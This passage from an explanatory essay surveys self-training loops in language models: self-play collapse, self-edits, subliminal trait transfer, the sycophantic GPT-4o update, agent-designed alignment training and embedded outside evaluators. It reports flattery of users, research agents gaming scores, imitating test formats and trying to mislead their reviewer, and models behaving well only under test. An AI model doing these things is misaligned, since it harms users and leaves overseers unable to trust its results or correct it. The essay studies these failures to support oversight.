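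Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, investigated what keeps this kind of loop stable. In their main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote Python programs and predicted their output. They varied three things:

- **The solver's reward.** The solver earned it either for matching the interpreter's output or for agreement among its own 16 answers.
- **The task-setter's reward.** This was higher when the solver got more answers wrong, according to either the interpreter or the task-setter's own claimed answer.
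- **The gate.** When it was on, a program entered the training data only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice.

The model started with an accuracy of about 14% and finished as follows:

| Task-setter's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Interpreter | 71% | 0.2% |
| Interpreter | Agreement | 67% | 0.2% |
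| Own claimed answer | Agreement | 67% | 0.7% |
| Own claimed answer | Interpreter | not tested | 0.6% |

Without the gate, the solver could earn the full agreement reward by giving the same wrong answer 16 times. Rewarding correct answers did not help either, because the task-setter wrote programs whose output could vary between runs, and the reward then gave the solver little information.

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language where every valid program has exactly one whole-number answer. Solvers rewarded for correct answers no longer collapsed without the gate, but those rewarded for agreement still did. So a loop can work without a separate gate if its tasks cannot be ambiguous and its reward is sound. The benefits of the gate are less certain in this language, because accuracy rose from about 53% to 60–63% on a test of only 150 problems, where chance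 could move the score by several points.

Most surprisingly, a solver rewarded only for agreement reached 67% with the gate on. The gate ensured that each question had a definite answer but did not give the solver that answer. He et al. found that rewards like this eventually make models worse, and Pu et al. trained for at most 700 steps, so a longer run might still have failed.

They also let a share of the bad programs through. At 5%, the solver's agreement with itself rose well above its accuracy during training, but its accuracy on test problems of the same kind barely changed. Raising the share from 20% to 40% cut that test accuracy from 65% to 0.4%. The average across a broader set of tests was still 33%, slightly above its starting value, so anyone watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

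Even with a strict gate, the solver stopped improving after about step 440 when both rewards relied on the interpreter. It learned quickly for about the first 160 steps, then more slowly as it reused old problems. In the version without correct answers in either reward, fewer than 1% of newly written programs were entering the training data late in the run.

### Problems that are not worth solving

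Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, argue that self-play often stalls because the task-setter learns to exploit its reward. Most loops reward it only for problems of the right difficulty, and a problem can be suitably hard without teaching anything useful. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a judge of the problems. They tested it on theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs:

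1. For each theorem the Solver has not yet proved, a Conjecturer writes a related but simpler problem.
2. The Solver makes eight attempts at each theorem and each new problem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Solver trains on its correct proofs of problems it solved no more than half the time.
4. A Guide scores each new problem for relevance and clarity. The Conjecturer's reward is this score multiplied by the share of attempts that failed. It gets nothing for problems the Solver never solved, or for the easiest 30%.

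All three roles began as the same 7-billion-parameter model. The Guide had a little extra training to give scores in the right format and then stayed frozen.

After 6.3 million attempts, the system had solved more of its 3,323 theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family could solve in four tries each. The comparison is uneven because the smaller model had trained on these theorems and made nearly 1,900 attempts for each one, counting its practice problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning is a more useful comparison, and Bailey and colleagues estimate that self-play would eventually solve 7% more theorems than it would. Self-play also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, though with twice as many attempts.

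Without the Guide, the Conjecturer's problems degenerated. More than 80% required proving that at least one of several statements was true, compared with under 10% of the original theorems, and their conclusions became almost ten times as long. The Solver had more problems it could learn from, but solved fewer of the theorems that mattered. Lean accepted only correct proofs throughout, but it did not check whether the problems were worth solving.

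The Guide had a modest effect on the final result. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the system would eventually solve 67.1% of the theorems with it and 65.5% without it, and they advise caution about differences below 1.1%. Freezing the Conjecturer was worse than training it without a Guide, because the Solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the frozen Conjecturer could write.

A loss of variety in the Solver's attempts can also stall the Conjecturer. With another training method, the attempts became so similar that the Solver solved most problems either every time or never. The Conjecturer got no reward for either kind of problem, so it stopped learning.

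### Models that write their own updates

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write the material for its own updates. Their system, SEAL, calls each set of material a self-edit. In the main experiment, it learned facts from short passages:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several sets of notes on what follows from it.
2. For each set, the system fine-tunes a copy of the model on the notes.
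3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The notes that led to the best score become training data, so the model learns to write more notes like them.

SEAL is closer to a self-regulating interface than most self-training loops are, because it tests the effect of each update instead of just scoring answers. It also learns to write better updates, so it has something in common with a self-modifying system.

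Zweiger and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way for two rounds of 50 passages, then tested it on new passages, updating it on either one at a time or 200 together.

| Material used for the update | Accuracy, one passage | Accuracy, 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and notes from the untrained model | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
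| Passage and notes from SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Learning to write better notes added 7.3 percentage points with one passage but only 2.8 with 200. In a second experiment, SEAL chose how to train a small model on visual puzzles. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5% after it learned to make these choices. But the test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers chose because the model could solve them with the right training.

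Further rounds of training on the passages brought diminishing returns. The model also gradually forgot earlier passages as updates accumulated. SEAL's reward depended only on questions about the passage the model had just read, so it did not penalise forgetting.

Someone also had to supply those questions. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own while the passage is in its context. This would let SEAL learn from any text, but it would weaken the outside check. If the model misunderstood a passage, its notes and questions could contain the same mistake.

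SEAL's updates are fairly limited. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code that changes the system, but SEAL chooses only training data and settings. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), the model goes further and writes a program that changes its weights directly. The program compares the model's internal activity on right and wrong answers, then removes the difference from one of the model's layers. If the edited model solves more held-out problems, the system keeps the edit, and the edited model writes the next one. An edit can pass this test by luck, so it matters that the researchers kept separate problems for the final evaluation.

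### Traits hidden in ordinary data

People can read the notes and problems that a model writes for itself, but reading them may not reveal everything another model will learn from them. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that isn't made up entirely of correctly formatted numbers. Then they fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "cats".

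Reading the numbers would not reveal the preference. The signal seems to lie in small differences between the numbers the teacher picks and those the student would have picked. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that other researchers have found that traits can survive faithful paraphrasing and can even transfer through text that contradicts them. A filter that checks only meaning may miss such traits.

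The effect is fragile, however. Nief and colleagues studied students trained with LoRA, an efficient method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A higher rank allows the addition to make a more complex change. In one test with Qwen, the student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50% of answers at rank 32 but only 10% at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the weights, the effect disappeared.

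The result also depended on the opening instructions. The 50% figure came from a student that was given the same instructions in training and testing, including that it was Qwen. When the student was told in testing that it was ChatGPT, the figure was 20%, and with no test instructions it was 13%. So a developer who tests a model under only one set of instructions could miss a trait that appears under another.

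Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an unstable way to pass on behaviour. But Cloud and colleagues also found it in GPT-4.1 models that they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that training works. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites work in which traits spread through the choice of training examples rather than through number lists, and a self-training loop involves such choices all the time.

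These loops may also resemble the experiments because they often give a model special instructions while it writes data, then train a model on that data without those instructions, as in Constitutional AI. Whether traits from such instructions persist in practice is unknown, but the possibility is a reason to record the instructions with the data.

Reading the data can still catch false statements, badly written problems and obvious bias. Finding hidden traits requires other tests, such as comparing the model's answers to unrelated questions before and after training, but it is hard to know which questions to ask. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that can identify and block a trait without anyone knowing in advance what it is. Its experiments used only one model, and the method relies on the trait showing up consistently across tasks, so it might miss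 a trait that appears only in response to a particular phrase.

### Does a self-training loop confirm its own guesses?

A training loop can confirm its own guesses, as an adaptive menu can, because what a model writes in one round affects what it can learn in the next. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) derives the answer key for each new task from the current solver's responses, and the updated solver then supplies the answers for the next round. If most of the responses share a mistake, that mistake can be treated as the correct answer. Keeping the data from earlier rounds would not necessarily fix this, just as the earlier recommender kept every click and still settled on a preference set by chance.

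A training loop has an advantage over the menu when it uses a sound checker. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts. A majority vote among its answers would almost certainly reject that proof, but a proof checker would accept it, and training could then make similar proofs more common. The information that the proof is correct comes from the checker, so the self-confirmation lesson applies most strongly to loops that rely on the model's own agreement or judgment. Pu and colleagues' experiment supports this, since the same agreement reward led to improvement with an outside check on the tasks and collapse without one.

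But a checker cannot select an answer the model never writes, or test the model on a problem nobody sets. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside problems. Bailey and colleagues' unsolved theorems served this purpose by giving the Conjecturer a target. When they removed the theorems from the Conjecturer's instructions and the Guide from its reward, it still wrote many difficult problems. The Solver learned to solve many of them, but did no better on the original theorems than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

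## Who can inspect, correct or stop a self-training loop?

Someone who disliked the adaptive menus in Microsoft Office 2000 could turn them off. People who talk to a language model can't turn off its training, and they often don't know when it last changed. An interface's user could both notice a bad change and reverse it, but with a language model these jobs fall to several groups:

| | What they can see | What they can change |
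|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, training data, rewards and test results | All of these, and whether to release the model |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Nothing directly, but they can publish findings |
| Person using the model | Its answers and their own settings | Their settings, and the ratings they give |
| Public | What developers and evaluators publish | Very little directly, but they can complain or press for laws |

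The developer has most of the power over the loop, but the model's answers affect other people too. Outsiders have a few direct controls. For example, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* notes that OpenAI names its web crawler and that website owners can block it. Blocking keeps that crawler off their pages but doesn't affect what a model learns from text it wrote itself.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

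In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI explained the problem briefly within days in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and at greater length on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

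OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once. Some reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed how the model handled memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

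An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the existing rewards give a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w in the total, the flattering answer wins when

0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

or when w is more than one third. Two changes that each moved 0.2 of the weight towards what users like would both pass a separate test. Together they would make flattery the better-rewarded answer.

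Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of people, seemed to like it. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results than to the experts' impressions and released the model.

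The update reached users over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation starts, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Outsiders could tell that the behaviour was wrong, but not what caused it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it clearly contradicted the Model Spec, which has a section on avoiding sycophancy. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted the system prompt, and he looked for the cause by comparing it with the prompt used after the rollback. But OpenAI's explanation was about training, and comparing prompts could not have revealed a new reward.

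### Approval and benefit

The GPT-4o update was not self-rewarding, because the new reward came from people's ratings. But a model can influence these ratings by flattering people, so they don't provide the outside check that self-training loops usually lack.

The A/B test had the same weakness because it used much the same measure, though with different people. OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on them.

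Users may rate a model's advice before they know how it will turn out. Someone who asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant may give a thumbs-up to an answer that calls the plan brave and a thumbs-down to one with questions about the lease. A year later they might rate the two answers differently, but the original ratings will already have affected the model. Users of the typing program PREDICT also liked it even when it slowed them down, but timing their typing could reveal the slowdown within minutes.

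OpenAI concluded that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that people soon regret. It would help less when someone stays satisfied for months with an adviser who never disagrees. Measuring what happened to users would be better, but those results arrive late and depend partly on luck, and OpenAI may have no right to know them.

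Users' ratings are still useful. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is more ambiguous, since people give it to pleasing answers as well as good ones. A developer could therefore use thumbs-down ratings to find problems without rewarding the model for thumbs-up ratings, although a model can also avoid a thumbs-down by agreeing with everyone.

OpenAI also promised users more control, including a choice of default personalities. Users can already ask for blunter answers in custom instructions. But few students opened Tutor's explanations, and someone who enjoys flattery has even less reason to look for a setting that stops it. Personal settings also don't change the training reward for everyone else.

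### What a scrutable training loop would record

Kay wanted a user model to keep its evidence and show how it reached its conclusions. A training loop could do the same for each round. The table applies this to the second round of Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop, with invented scores:

| What to record | Example | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The source of each training example | A fixed model wrote the prompt, and M₂ wrote both answers | Data from a model that later turned out to be faulty |
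| The judge's version and instructions | M₂, with the five-point marking instructions | Scores that moved because the judge changed |
| The reason for accepting it | Average scores of 4.7 and 2.3, with the judge's justifications | Praise for things the answer did not do |
| The change in behaviour after the round | Answers 64% longer, maths accuracy down from 59.3% to 57.7% | Side effects that no reward penalised |

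The third record needs the most caution, because a judge's written justification may not be the real cause of its score. The program's selection rule is more reliable. If the loop kept a pair because its answers had the highest and lowest averages, the scores alone can confirm it.

Even a complete list of examples would not show which ones caused a particular behaviour. Data attribution estimates how much each example contributed. The most direct method is to leave out an example, train again and compare the two models. Doing this for every pair in that round would take 6,942 extra training runs. Leaving out one pair at a time might also reveal no effect if thousands of examples each contributed a little, as can happen with traits hidden in ordinary data.

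Leaving out whole groups is more practical. A developer could train once without the data from one earlier model, or without one of the rewards. This is close to how OpenAI tests its proposed changes, but testing each change separately misses how they interact. Testing every combination would take eight runs for three changes and 1,024 for ten.

Developers also publish system cards, documents that describe a model and its safety tests. OpenAI writes them for big launches. It expected the April update to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce the update proactively, and its release notes did not describe the changes in enough detail. OpenAI has since promised to explain the known limitations of smaller updates too. These explanations give the public a better description of the finished model, but not the training examples or the reasons for accepting them.

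### Agents that devised training methods

A more detailed set of records comes from an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents designed the training themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce, including deception and sycophancy. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, repeating the same cycle:

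1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the results so far, then chooses a training method.
2. It writes a short paper explaining the method, the data and the reasons for trying it. The system freezes this paper before any results exist, so the agent can't change its explanation to fit them.
3. Another copy of Claude reads the code. It rejects methods that use test data or copy a stronger model's answers. A further check rejects code that differs from the paper. Any edit to the code requires new approval.
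4. The method trains a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result, with the code, where the other agents can see it.

The best methods closed from 26% (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. In all ten cases, the trained model also did better on a test hidden from the agents. About 74% of the methods used the small model's own output as training data, so many of them were self-training loops that another model designed.

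The agents also beat experienced researchers' best ideas on all seven problems for which the researchers had proposed any. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so chance probably inflated it.

In a smaller study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated test of the ten behaviours. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 examples, but the test covered only those ten behaviours.

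The logs of all 1,601 attempts, which included the agents' written reasoning, made it possible to look for cheating. A model searched them, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious attempts and confirmed cheating in 39. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Ten agents wrote training data that imitated the format of a test, and eight tried to mislead the reviewer. Some did more than one of these things. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, through a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

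A log of every attempt can expose a lucky rerun, but a frozen paper can't, because it is just as accurate the second time. The number of cheats may be higher than 39, since the monitor could have missed some, and the researchers say these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Keeping records may also have helped the agents do their work. In a test on sycophancy, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap when they could read one another's results and 17.1% when they could not, though each figure comes from a single run.

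*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce safety failures with little human involvement. Anthropic reports another experiment in which nine agents closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on correct labels, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

### Approval, limits and stopping rules

Requiring approval before each update gives someone a chance to refuse it. The main expense is the reviewer's time. Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run. At the researchers' rate, half an hour of human review for each of the 1,601 methods would have cost about $120,000. A model can review them for far less money, but if it is built on the same model as the agents, it may overlook the same things they do.

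Approval also depends on what the reviewer is willing to refuse. People at OpenAI approved the GPT-4o update after some testers had expressed doubts. OpenAI now says it will block a launch over problems with deception or personality, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also plans to let some volunteers try certain updates before release. These steps will delay some good updates, and people's impressions can be wrong too.

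A loop can also limit how much a model changes in each round, either by capping the training time or by penalising the model for moving too far from its previous version. This gives people time to notice a problem, but it also slows useful changes, and many small changes can still add up to a large one.

Another kind of limit applies to behaviour. The agents' methods had to preserve the small model's general abilities, and the system rejected a method if the model's score on any of three tests was clearly worse than before. "Clearly" meant that the 95% confidence intervals for the two scores did not overlap. With n questions and a score of p, each interval extends about

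1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

on either side. For 200 questions and a score of 70%, this is 6.4 percentage points, so a model could lose more than 12 points and still pass. Scores for following instructions did fall on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner accordingly treat this test as a way to rule out a collapse, not as proof that the model's abilities are unchanged.

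In a loop with many rounds, such a test could miss a steady decline if it compared each version only with the one before. A model could fall from 70% to 60% to 50% and pass the test each time. Comparing every version with the original as well would catch this. Using 5,000 questions instead of 200 would reduce the loss that could go undetected to about 2.5 points, but would take 25 times as much testing.

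A held-out test, made of questions that the loop never trains on, can trigger a stop automatically. The developer must prevent the loop from adapting to the test, or it stops being useful. In the Anthropic experiment, the operating system blocked the agents from accessing the hidden test data. But the researchers used that test to choose which leading method to study further, so they used a separate test for the final evaluation.

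Automatic stops can also be too sensitive. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm in each round and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 rounds is 64%. Requiring two failures in a row would cut this to under 5%, but a real problem would then continue for at least one more round. Automatic stops also can't catch a behaviour that nobody measures. A test for sycophancy might have stopped the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI did not require one until afterwards.

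### Why a model is harder to undo than a menu

Restoring a saved copy of a model returns every weight to its earlier value. OpenAI could do this in about a day because it still had the previous version of GPT-4o. But a full restoration also removes any improvements that came with the update, so this one removed the changes to memory and the fresher data along with the new reward.

A user can move one menu item back without moving the others. A model doesn't store each thing it learns in a separate place. Suppose a model had only one weight, which starts at 0, and each training example moved that weight halfway towards a target. Example A has a target of 10, so the weight goes to 5. Example B has a target of 4, so the weight then goes to 4.5. Subtracting the 5 that A added would leave −0.5, but training on B alone would have given 2. The results differ because B's effect depended on A having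 come first. A real model has billions of weights and far more examples, so the effects are much harder to separate.

Self-training complicates this further because the model may have written B after learning from A. Without A, the model might have written B differently or not at all. To remove A's influence completely, the developer would have to restore the version from before A, generate new data and repeat all the later training. The developer therefore needs a record of which version wrote each example. Otherwise, data from a bad version could stay in the collection, and the restored model could learn that version's faults from it.

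OpenAI's change to the system prompt was faster than restoring the earlier weights and easier to reverse. But it only instructed the model to behave differently and didn't remove the tendency that training had produced. Neither remedy could undo what people had already done on the model's advice. A model that deliberately resisted correction would be even harder to fix, since it might behave well in tests and differently afterwards.

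### What outside evaluators can see

Developers control all of these measures and may have commercial reasons not to use them. OpenAI listed protection against "self-confirmation" as one benefit of its earlier work with outside testers, but those testers often saw only a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can cause harm inside a company long before its release. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

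In October, Anthropic announced that it was giving employee-like access to staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six people received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information, but according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), it cannot veto METR's conclusions.

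METR published two assessments in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold, which shows that the arrangement allows METR to disagree with Anthropic in public.

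The other assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but it said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty.

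OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. METR's part is the closest to inspecting a training loop. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can test versions of the model saved at different stages of the run, and read the model's attempts at tasks and the records from OpenAI's monitors. This should let METR see when a behaviour appeared, which a test of the finished model could not show.

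Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists the questions that Apollo's team of six has four months to study, including whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December examining OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce can read the models' unedited reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training, but needs OpenAI's approval for any further access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

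NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that the programme fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thought talking to staff was important because it reveals what an evaluator has overlooked. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to people beyond those it had already approved, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

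Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no agreed standard for what evaluators should see, how they should report it or who should pay them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on such work over five years. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs.

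Evaluators who can see a problem may still be unable to stop it. A month before METR's staff moved in, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had, and that some METR staff had close social ties to people at AI companies. METR's published disagreement with Anthropic answers part of the concern about independence, but not the one about authority. At OpenAI, Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to executives and then to the board committee, but its published terms do not let it halt a training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may not achieve much if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions.
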